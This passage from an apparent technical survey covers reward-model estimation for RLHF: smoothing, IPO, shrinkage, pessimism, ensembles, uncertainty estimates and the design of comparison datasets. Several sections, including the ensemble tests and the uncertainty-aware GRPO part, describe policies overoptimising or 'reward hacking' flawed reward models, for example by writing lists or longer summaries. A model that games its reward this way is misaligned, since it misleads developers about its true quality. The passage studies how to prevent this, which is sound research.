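The first experiment in the 2024 paper simulated only 60 comparisons, using the rare-pair design described earlier, extended to 10 and 20 options. With the maximum likelihood fit, the loss averaged over all pairs rose during training, and policies that moved far from the reference model lost true reward. With iterative data smoothing, the loss fell until convergence and the policy reached the best option.

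Pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each reward, failed in the same test. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it failed because nothing limited the size of the rewards, and a finite subtraction cannot offset a gap between rewards that keeps growing. They ran only one random seed and acknowledge that the relation between reward and KL divergence depends heavily on which comparisons the simulation draws. The experiment shows that their method can work on a case designed to make maximum likelihood fail, but not how often it works.

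The second experiment used the reward models described earlier, which have 125 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on HH-RLHF responses with preferences from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The ordinary models overfitted after one or two epochs, while the loss kept falling with iterative data smoothing. A 125-million-parameter policy trained against the smoothed rewards also kept gaining true reward after the policy trained against the ordinary rewards had started to lose it.

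On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell much less with further training. The resulting policies still differed greatly, so rewards with similar accuracy were not equally safe to optimise.

This is better evidence than the simulation, but it leaves the cause unclear. Iterative data smoothing may have helped by shrinking rare scores, by correcting noisy labels with predictions learned from similar text, or both. The developers also restored the best saved model at the end of each epoch, which is a form of early stopping. The models were small by current standards. The 6-billion-parameter judge generated its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the tests did not include human preferences that violate that model.

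### Label smoothing and bounded losses

Label smoothing softens every label by the same fixed amount. If the winner's label is 1 − ε instead of 1, a record without losses gives a lead of

log [(1 − ε) / ε],

which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Command A's developers used 0.999 for their most reliable labels, which limits the lead to 6.9, and 0.5 for ties.

Label smoothing limits the lead of a response that has won every comparison, but the limit is the same after one win as after 100. This stops leads from diverging but does not distinguish well-tested responses from barely tested ones. Label smoothing also shrinks scores that rest on many comparisons. With ε = 0.1 and an 80% win rate, the estimated lead is 1.05 however many comparisons there are, compared with a true lead of 1.39.

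Even so, smoothing can help in practice. *GRAM* (2025) calls it critical for training its reward models, despite poor results with language models in earlier work. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tested it on music reward models trained first on machine-made labels and then on real preferences. Without smoothing in the first stage, the loss on real preferences could exceed 1.2, while random guessing gives 0.69. Smoothing raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musical quality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matched the instructions. It also made accuracy depend less on when training stopped.

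Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, changes the loss function for training a policy directly on comparisons. As described earlier, direct preference optimisation keeps widening the implied reward difference after a one-sided record, whatever the strength β of the KL penalty. For each comparison, IPO instead minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the log-odds of the winner against the loser under the policy, minus the same log-odds under the reference model. The target is finite, so a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If the reference model gives two options equal probability and one always wins, IPO gives the winner 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1.

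In a simulation with three options and one comparison per pair, direct preference optimisation put all the probability on the option that won both its comparisons, at every penalty strength tested. IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. But IPO's target, like the limit set by label smoothing, is the same after one win as after 100.

IPO also cannot determine the probability of an option that nobody compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three options in which the policy can fit the comparisons between the first two perfectly while giving the third almost any probability. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that even when the comparisons cover every option, the best policy under IPO depends on how often each one is sampled.

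### Rare responses that are truly good or harmful

Shrinkage reduces the average error by treating extreme results from a few comparisons as mostly luck. When a rare response really is extreme, shrinkage understates how extreme it is. Suppose a harmful response has a true reward of −5 relative to an average response, and its only comparison was a loss to an average response. The normal prior with variance 1 gives it an estimated reward of −0.40. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the optimal policy then makes it 45% as likely as before, relative to the average response. With the true reward, the policy would make it about 22,000 times less likely. A poor response with a well-tested reward of −1 would become 14% as likely as before, so the policy would suppress it more than the harmful one.

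The same happens to a rare, excellent response. If its true reward is 3, its relative probability should rise 403-fold, but a reward of 0.40 after a single win raises it only 2.2-fold. The policy would seldom produce the response, so annotators who compare the policy's responses would rarely have a chance to correct the score.

Even a long record does not remove this drawback if the prior is narrow. In Glickman's analysis of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, cross-validation chose the equivalent of 80 imaginary games per team against the phantom player, about half the 162 real ones. This suits a league in which most teams are close in strength. But it moved the score of the Colorado Rockies, by far the weakest team, from −0.98 to −0.63, about two standard errors above what their own results indicate. The stronger shrinkage predicted held-out games better across the league, but it may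 still have been wrong for the Rockies.

Developers can reduce this drawback if they already know something about a rare kind of response. For example, they could centre the prior for dangerous medical advice well below zero instead of treating such advice as average until annotators have judged it. Glickman suggests a related extension that uses several phantom players of different strengths. If nobody anticipated a kind of response, only further comparisons can show whether an extreme first result was luck.

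## Estimating the uncertainty of a reward and subtracting it

Pessimism ranks responses by

estimated reward − c · standard error,

where c is a number that the developers choose. TrueSkill's displayed skill follows the same rule with c = 3. An earlier example had 100 equally good responses, 90 with a standard error of 0.2 and ten with a standard error of 2. One of the ten had the highest estimate about 99% of the time. With c = 2, one of them comes first about 19% of the time, and with c = 3 about 2%.

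Shrinkage protects less well in this example. A normal prior with variance 1 multiplies the ten imprecise estimates by 0.2, but they still vary about twice as much as the precise ones. An imprecise estimate comes first about 70% of the time.

### Uncertainty relative to a reference response

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so a single reward has no meaningful standard error. Zhu and colleagues' 2023 paper on linear rewards gives an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Because the first feature is the same in both, comparing them gives no information about its weight, and the uncertainty of either reward is unbounded. The difference between the rewards depends only on the second weight, which the comparisons measure. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector v from the features of every response.

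When items are scored separately and have similar strength, the standard error of item i's score relative to item j's is about 2 · √R_ij, where R_ij is the effective resistance between them. Relative to the average score of all items, the standard error is about 2 · √(L⁺_ii), where L⁺_ii is item i's diagonal entry in the pseudo-inverse of the Laplacian.

The choice of reference can change the ranking. In the earlier example with two groups of five responses, a single weakly tested pair connected the groups.

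| Response | Standard error relative to A2 | Standard error relative to the average of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| B2 | 1.08 | 0.55 |

With A2 as the reference and c = 2, B2's estimate must be 1.6 points higher than A3's for B2 to rank above A3. With the average as the reference, B2 and A3 get the same penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference. For a policy, a typical response of the reference model to the same prompt is a natural choice, because the policy would write something similar without further training.

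### The penalty for a linear reward model

For a linear reward model, the standard error comes from the inverse of the Fisher information. Zhu and colleagues use a simpler matrix that leaves out the factor p(1 − p), and they apply the penalty to a whole policy. If φ̄ is the average of the features of the policy's responses, its pessimistic value is

(φ̄ − v)ᵀθ̂ − f · √[(φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v)].

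Here Σ_λ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, and f sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the estimated citation weight in the length-and-citation example is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.63. With c = 1, each added unit of citation use raises the estimated reward by 0.5 and the penalty by 0.63, so the best pessimistic policy adds no citations. After 990 more comparisons that vary citations, the standard error falls to 0.06. If the estimate is still 0.5 and β is 0.5, the policy adds about 0.9 units, compared with 1 unit without the penalty.

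### The guarantee and its conditions

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward of the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy's by at most

C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²] · √[(φ̄* − v)ᵀ Σ_λ⁻¹ (φ̄* − v)],

where φ̄* is the average of the features of the best policy's responses, d the number of features, n the number of comparisons and B a limit on the length of the weight vector.

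In the proof, a large enough f ensures that no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. This pessimistic value is below the best policy's true value by at most twice the best policy's penalty.

The comparisons therefore have to cover the best policy's responses, but not every bad response a policy might produce. If the compared responses don't differ in a feature that the best policy depends on, the last factor can be extremely large. The same bound holds if any other policy replaces the best one, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

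The rewards also have to be bounded, because the factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, as does a similar factor in the earlier bound on accuracy. Without a limit, pessimism can fail, as it did in the small simulation of iterative data smoothing. After one win, the simpler matrix gives a standard error of 2 however long training continues, so if training has raised the winner's lead to 9.2, subtracting two standard errors still leaves a lead of 5.2.

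When both conditions hold, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest maximum likelihood estimate has an average loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem is less helpful for choosing c. Training can move a policy in any direction of feature space, so the penalty has to cover errors in all directions at once. For normally distributed errors and 95% confidence, this takes about 2.4 standard errors with two features, but about 65 with 4,096. Penalties that large would rule out nearly any change to the policy, and developers use much smaller ones, which lack the theorem's guarantee.

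### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same task. The average of their rewards serves as the reward estimate, and the standard deviation serves as its uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that each model can add a different constant to all its rewards for a prompt. This makes the raw rewards look uncertain even where the models agree about every difference between responses. A small training penalty corrects this by keeping the two rewards in each comparison centred on zero.

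An ensemble of five full reward models requires five training runs and five evaluations of every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a shared network, use extra memory and computation. Less demanding methods train several small output networks on one frozen language model, or switch off random parts of a single network and record how much the reward changes.

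If an ensemble's members differ only in their random starting values, their disagreement can fail to reflect the error from having few comparisons. Suppose ten comparisons happen to give the weight on citations the wrong sign. A linear reward model has a single best fit, so all members converge to the same wrong weight. Their disagreement is zero, but the correct standard error is 0.63. Training each member on a random resample of the comparisons would capture some of this uncertainty.

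Ensemble members can also share a bias. If five members have independent errors with standard deviation 1 and a shared error with standard deviation 1, their average has a standard error of 1.10. Assuming that all the errors were independent would give 0.45. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of members grows, the independent errors disappear and the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average reward.

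### Early ensemble tests

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. It tested three rules for combining their rewards: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single model, or up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not.

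In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) later introduced a method that fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Policies trained on that model's rewards did better without a KL penalty than with one.

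The wrong labels in the ensemble tests were random, which favours averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and obtained less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but when two with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

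For summaries chosen by the largest reward models, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' rewards from their average made little difference, and the average alone usually performed best or nearly so. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging rather than from subtracting uncertainty.

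Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed when all members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

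### A distribution over the last layer

A Laplace approximation replaces the single best set of weights with a normal distribution centred on it. The curvature of the training loss determines its width. For the last layer alone, the calculation is the same as in the linear case. The covariance of the weights is the inverse of the sum of the Fisher information and a term for the prior.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) use only the last layer because the matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters. A billion-parameter network would need 10^18 entries, while their last layer, with about 512 parameters, needs only about 262,000. They calculate the matrix after ordinary training and need no additional reward models.

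The last-layer method accounts for the sampling error that ensembles trained on identical data can miss, but it treats the features as correct. If the frozen network gives a harmful answer and a harmless one nearly the same features, the method assigns both about the same uncertainty. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the approximation to LoRA adapters throughout the network, which also captures some uncertainty about the features.

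Implementations can also lose information about the difference between two rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of several methods, calculates an interval for each reward separately, then bounds a win probability by combining the upper end of one interval with the lower end of the other. Suppose two answers differ by one unit of length and share an unusual tone that no comparison varied, which gives each reward a standard error of 1. The tone cancels out of the margin, so the margin's standard error is only 0.06, but the separate intervals allow an error of 2 in either direction.

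### Networks that output a variance

A reward model can instead output a mean and a variance for each response. Training treats the reward as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and averages the win probability over the draws. The extra output adds almost no computation.

The variance mainly represents disagreement between annotators, which more data does not remove. If annotators split evenly over a thousand comparisons of two poems, a high variance may be appropriate even though their average preference is known precisely. The training loss does not make the variance high for kinds of responses that annotators never saw. Win rates also aren't enough to determine both the variance and the reward difference. A 60% win rate fits a difference of 0.4 without noise, or a difference of 1 with noise of standard deviation 3.6.

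Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, predict several quantiles of a response's rating and adjust the resulting interval on held-out data so that it contains the true rating 90% of the time. They use the interval in GRPO, a training method that measures each reward against the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. In their example, a wordy response gets a reward of 20 and a helpful one 8, and the group average is 9. Ordinary GRPO reinforces the wordy response and discourages the helpful one. Their version multiplies each response's deviation from the average by

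signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

The wordy response then has almost no effect on training. This is closer to shrinkage than to pessimism, because it reduces the uncertain response's influence on the policy instead of making the policy less likely to produce that response.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test how well it predicts ratings. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, its predictions explained 54.3% of the variation on HelpSteer, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative, and 79.4% on UltraFeedback, compared with 77.0%. The 90% figure holds on average for responses like those in the held-out data, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when training moves the policy far from those responses.

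### Calibration where comparisons are scarce

A reward model is calibrated if, for example, responses it gives a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* tested the calibration of two kinds of ensemble, random switching-off (dropout), and a distribution over last-layer weights. The models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the training sets had 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. On the RewardBench benchmark, predicted win probabilities were typically off by less than 10 percentage points on average. No method was consistently best, and starting from a network already trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method.

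Like overall accuracy in the length-and-citation example, these averages hardly reflect errors on rare kinds of response. The measure for the intervals counts only cases where the observed win rate falls outside the predicted bounds, so intervals from 0% to 100% would score perfectly.

A more direct test would group held-out comparisons by how well the training data cover them and check each group separately. For citations, 100 new comparisons would give an estimate of the win rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Training on those 100 comparisons instead would reduce the standard error of the citation weight from 0.63 to 0.19, so developers have a reason not to hold them out.

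*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Researchers can check these estimates by completing the solution many times and seeing how often the answer is correct. The models overestimated success, especially for solutions by weaker language models and for harder competition problems. Further training on measured success rates removed most of the bias. This supports checking difficult cases separately, but hard problems are not necessarily rare, and these rewards do not come from comparisons.

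### Penalising novelty

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty for unusual responses from the reward. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The penalty is this network's error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar responses. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the reward.

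They trained the penalty on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then selected the best of 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test set | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

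The penalty helped on all three test sets, but ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked even better on the two sets that the penalty had not been trained on, evidently because the reward model was inaccurate there. The penalty measures distance from the language model's usual responses rather than from the responses that annotators compared, so it would fail to penalize a common kind of response that annotators never judged.

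Huang and colleagues, in their study of best-of-n sampling, limit large rewards without estimating uncertainty for each response. Their method multiplies a response's original probability by

max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β),

where λ is chosen so that the average multiplier is 1. A high reward therefore raises the probability linearly, not exponentially. With β = 1, a one-in-a-million response whose reward is 13.8 too high makes up only about 15 in a million responses under this rule, instead of about half under a KL penalty. Yu and colleagues object that this treats all unusual responses alike and can prevent the selection of better ones.

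### Good but unusual responses

The same objection applies to subtracting a standard error. Suppose a familiar response has an estimated reward of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, and an unusual one has an estimated reward of 2 with a standard error of 0.8. Subtracting two standard errors (c = 2) gives pessimistic rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, so the familiar response ranks higher. Yet if all true rewards were equally plausible beforehand, the unusual response has an 89% chance of being better. It also ranks higher under shrinkage with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, which gives estimates of 1.22 for the unusual response and 0.99 for the familiar one.

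If the prior is correct, choosing the highest shrunken estimate gives the highest average reward, and pessimism can only lower it. The reasons for pessimism are therefore that the prior may be wrong, or that a harmful response is worse than a missed improvement. The previous section's rare responses, each compared once with an average response, show both effects. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies their probability, relative to an average response, by the following factors.

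| Response | Shrinkage only | Shrinkage and pessimism, c = 1 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, lost its comparison | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.00005 |
| Excellent, won its comparison | 2.2 | 0.37 | 403 |

Pessimism makes the harmful response much rarer, but it also makes the excellent one rarer than it was before training. As with shrinkage alone, annotators who see only the policy's responses would rarely correct the excellent response's score.

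One reply is to have the deployed policy avoid responses with uncertain rewards while a separate data-collection process sends those responses to annotators. Zhu and colleagues point out that their formula also identifies which comparisons to collect, those between responses whose feature difference the data cover worst. Yu and colleagues adapted their penalty from "curiosity", a method that rewards a learning system for reaching unfamiliar situations, by reversing the sign of that reward.

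This works if developers can generate the unusual responses and pay for further judgements before training the next policy. It is harder to justify when the judgements come from users of the deployed system, because those users must see the responses that pessimism is supposed to withhold. The approach also depends on the uncertainty estimate. The reward models in Eisenstein's ensembles all overrated lists, so penalising disagreement between them would not have stopped the policy from writing lists, and using disagreement to choose responses for annotation would not have selected those lists.

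## Planning which responses to compare before labelling starts

Shrinkage and pessimism limit the damage from scores that rest on few comparisons. Developers can also prevent some of it by choosing the comparisons well. Suppose they have ten responses of similar strength to one prompt and can pay for 90 comparisons. The table shows approximate standard errors, calculated from effective resistance, for the score differences under five designs.

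| Design | Standard error, compared pairs | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair twice | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Each response against three others, six times each | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Star: one reference response against each of the others, ten times | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Circle: each response against its two neighbours, nine times each | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Chain: the same without the link between the ends, ten times each | 0.63 | 1.90 |

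The middle column is constant because the average effective resistance over the comparisons in any connected design is the number of responses minus one, divided by the number of comparisons. Here that is 9/90, or 0.1. The designs differ only in how precisely they estimate the pairs that annotators never compared. If the two ends of the chain are equally good, an estimate within two standard errors of the truth could put the probability that one beats the other anywhere between 2% and 98%.

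In the second design, for any two responses that are not compared with each other, exactly one other response is compared with both. The design uses only a third of the possible pairs, but its estimates are nearly as precise as those from comparing every pair.

The star and the chain also produce infinite scores more often. Each has nine links with ten comparisons per link, and Ford's condition fails if the same response wins all ten comparisons on any link. For equally good responses, the chance of failure is about 1.7%, compared with about 1 in 13,000 when annotators compare every pair twice.

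### A minimum for every response and several bridges

An uneven design can make the estimate for a single response much less precise. Suppose one response gets only two comparisons, and annotators spread the other 88 evenly over the pairs among the other nine. The first response's standard error against most of the others is about 1.5, while the standard error between the other nine falls only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. The first response also has a 50% chance of either winning both comparisons or losing both, which would make its estimated score infinite.

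If a response has k comparisons, the estimated difference between its reward and any other response's has a standard error of at least 2/√k, however well the other comparisons are chosen. That minimum is 1 for four comparisons and 0.5 for 16. Developers can use this formula to set a minimum number of comparisons for every response.

The same reasoning applies to groups. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011), a survey of experimental design, proves that if c comparisons join a group of m items to the other n, then

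algebraic connectivity ≤ c · (1/m + 1/n).

For the neglected response, c is 2 and the limit on algebraic connectivity is 2.2, compared with a value of 20 when every pair is compared twice. For the earlier example of two groups of five with four comparisons between them, the limit is 1.6 and the actual value is 1.5.

Spreading the comparisons between groups over several pairs also helps, mainly by protecting against pairs that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the log-odds of a typical pair differ from the model's prediction by 0.5, linking the groups through a single pair puts an error of 0.5 in the estimated gap between them, however often annotators repeat the comparison. With four linking pairs whose deviations are independent, the error is about 0.25. Spreading the comparisons reduces the standard error only slightly. In the two-group example, moving the four comparisons from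 A1 and B1 to four separate pairs lowers the largest standard error from 1.08 to 1.05.

Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, tested how much a few well-placed comparisons can improve a large dataset. They converted Yahoo users' film ratings into 8.3 million comparisons among 2,367 films. Their procedure finds the direction in which the comparison graph is most weakly connected, adds a comparison between the two films furthest apart in that direction, and repeats. It does not use the results of the comparisons, so developers could plan all the additions in advance.

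Adding 832 comparisons this way (0.01% of the total) raised algebraic connectivity from 154 to 333, while adding the same number at random left it at 154. Most of the increase came from links between two weakly connected parts of the graph. Algebraic connectivity measures only the weakest direction, so the average error across all films probably fell much less.

### When there are too many pairs

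A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. If annotators can make only 400 comparisons, developers can have them compare each response with eight others chosen at random. The typical standard error is then about 1.1, while an ideal design that spread the 400 comparisons evenly over all pairs would reach 1.0.

Choosing 400 pairs from 100 responses completely at random is riskier than giving each response exactly eight comparisons, because on average one or two responses will get two comparisons or fewer. Even with exactly eight each, if all the responses are equally good, there is about a 50% chance that at least one wins or loses all eight. Developers therefore need either shrinkage or a higher minimum number of comparisons per response. With 16 each, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

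Random designs that give every item the same number of opponents usually work well because they are expanders, sparse graphs in which every group of items has many links to the rest. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders with few links per item when comparisons are scarce. They also tested five designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. As the theory predicts, comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest. However, these tasks have right answers, which judgements of responses often lack.

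With very few comparisons, it is no longer best to compare every item equally often. If there is one comparison fewer than there are items, the star has the lowest average variance of any connected design. With as many comparisons as items, the best design for 13 or more items is a triangle with all the other items attached to one of its corners. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* reports that such results shocked statisticians, who were used to giving every item the same number of observations. It also describes work suggesting that designs with nearly equal numbers of comparisons for each item become best somewhere above an average of three or four comparisons per item.

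These results apply to the circle of 16 responses that NVIDIA's developers used for Nemotron 3 Nano. The circle has an average effective resistance of 2.8, while the triangle design has 1.8 with the same 16 calls to the judge. But the triangle design depends heavily on the response at one corner, because 13 of the 16 responses are compared only with that one. With win-or-loss verdicts, each of those 13 would have only a single win or a single loss, so the design suits only judges that return grades.

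### Reference responses and rankings

Using a reference response makes a dataset easy to extend, because each new response needs to be compared only with the reference, but it does not improve precision. In the 90-comparison example, even the difference between the reference and another response has a standard error of 0.63 in the star design, the same as when annotators compare every pair twice.

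The reference also has to be similar in quality to the other responses. If its score is 2 higher than each of theirs, the standard error of the score difference between two other responses rises from 0.89 to 1.38, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of the nine loses all ten of its comparisons. Comparing the other eight responses with two references lowers the standard error between two of those eight only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.84, but it creates loops in the graph, which let developers check whether the results fit a single set of scores.

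Annotators can also rank several responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on.

| Responses shown | Pairs in a full ranking | Separate comparisons with the same information | The same, if the annotator picks only the best |
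|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

Between six and seven full rankings of the ten responses give as much information as the 90 pairwise comparisons. An analyst who treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as independent comparisons will report standard errors only a little over half as large as they should be.

In this calculation, picking the best response is never worth more than two comparisons, however many responses the annotator sees. This agrees with a theorem by Shah and colleagues that choosing from more options changes the error only by a constant factor. They also cite advice from psychology against offering people more than seven options, and they expect choices to become noisier as options are added. The table does not include this extra noise.

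The number of responses per prompt also matters for test sets. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated annotation with a fixed number of comparisons and measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policy. Using more responses per prompt improved the prediction for best-of-n sampling, though the benefit shrank quickly. Using more responses made no significant difference for reinforcement learning.

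### Repeated labels or new pairs

Individual judgements are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people compared pairs of responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect this much agreement if each judgement matched the person's usual preference 80% of the time.

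A label on a new pair reduces random error as much as another label on an old pair, and it also averages over differences between responses that the reward model's features miss. Noise alone is therefore not a reason to label the same pair again. Suppose developers want to estimate the value of citations, and the two responses in each pair also differ in other ways worth about one point in either direction. The standard error of the citation weight is roughly 0.22 with one label on each of 100 pairs, compared with roughly 0.30 with five labels on each of 20 pairs.

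Repeated labels are useful when the pair itself matters, as in a test set. They also show how noisy the annotators are, which developers cannot learn from single labels. If new pairs cost much more to write or find than to judge, repeating labels can be cheaper.

New pairs or repeated labels from the same judge will not remove systematic errors, so these need a different remedy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a reward model's training data brought almost no improvement. After people and models checked and filtered the data, 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. Filtering changes which pairs remain as well as how accurate their labels are, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from correcting labels.

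### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the reward offset between prompts undetermined. In a comparison across prompts, the annotator sees two prompts, each with one response, and judges which response answers its own prompt better. Such comparisons can link the separate pieces of the comparison graph, but only if responses appear in more than one comparison, since otherwise the graph still consists of isolated pairs.

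With only one comparison joining two prompts, the estimated offset between them has a standard error of at least 2, so estimating every prompt's offset precisely would take many comparisons. The experiments so far support comparing across prompts for a different reason, that responses to different prompts vary more. Suppose the standard deviation of citation use is 0.3 among responses to one prompt and 1 across the whole dataset. The average squared difference between two responses is then 0.18 within a prompt and 2 across prompts. For evenly matched pairs, a comparison across prompts therefore gives about 11 times as much information about the citation weight as one within a prompt.

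This calculation assumes that citations are worth the same for every prompt. If people ask for citations mainly on topics where answers tend to be good anyway, comparisons across prompts can make citations look more valuable than they are.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 40,000 comparisons. They generated two responses to each prompt, then trained some reward models on comparisons between those two responses and others on comparisons between responses drawn at random from the whole dataset. The models trained on random pairs were better at picking the best of 500 responses to a new prompt. Better estimates of the offsets between prompts cannot explain this gain, because the task depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt.

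To find the cause, they used a reward model to score ten responses to each prompt and built two further datasets. When the pairs consisted of the two middle-scoring responses, comparisons within prompts often produced nearly useless reward models, and comparisons across prompts helped greatly. When the pairs consisted of the best and worst responses, comparisons across prompts made little difference. Random pairs had reward differences about as small as those between the middle responses, so comparing across prompts may often help developers.

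Shen and colleagues repeated the test with eight methods for choosing which pairs to label. With every method, comparisons across prompts improved the reward models in most cases. The gain was largest for a method that picks the pairs whose responses get the closest scores from the current model.

### Whether people can compare across prompts

Both experiments used reward models as judges. A reward model can compare any two responses because it scores each one, even if its training data did not determine the offsets between prompts. The experiments therefore show that a new reward model can learn from such a judge, but not that people would judge the responses the same way.

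Shen and colleagues say that for comparisons across prompts to be useful, people's judgements must follow a single scale that covers all prompts, and small changes to a prompt must not greatly change the value of a response. If the scale changes abruptly from one prompt to the next, we learn little about either from a comparison across them.

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 human comparisons on Mechanical Turk, including both kinds. They had two annotators judge each comparison and measured how often the two agreed.

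| Dataset | Agreement within a prompt | Agreement across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 70.1% | 68.8% |

If the comparisons were split evenly over the four conditions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The drop for summaries is then probably real, but the drop for the helpfulness data could easily be chance. People can therefore compare responses across prompts, with somewhat more noise on at least one task. If the lower agreement on summaries comes entirely from extra noise, each label across prompts carries roughly 60% as much information as a label within a prompt. The greater variety of pairs across prompts could more than make up for that.

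Annotators gave a clear preference in 71% of the comparisons between responses to different prompts and declared a tie in 29%. Some of these comparisons paired a response that had won its same-prompt comparison with one that had lost, and annotators preferred the earlier loser in 19% of them. These preferences can be consistent with the earlier results, because the loser of two good responses can be better than the winner of two bad ones. Comparisons within a prompt cannot provide this kind of information.

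Some pairs of responses are harder to judge. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an answer about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. Annotators would have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and their choices might reflect the prompts more than the responses. Bansal and colleagues suggest pairing responses only when their prompts are reasonably similar.

They also trained policies on summaries with the total number of comparisons held fixed. Replacing half of the ordinary comparisons with comparisons across prompts raised the win rate against reference summaries by 4.2 percentage points. ChatGPT supplied the training labels and judged the results, so this experiment provides little evidence about human labels. No study described here trains a reward model on human comparisons across prompts and then tests it against human judgements.

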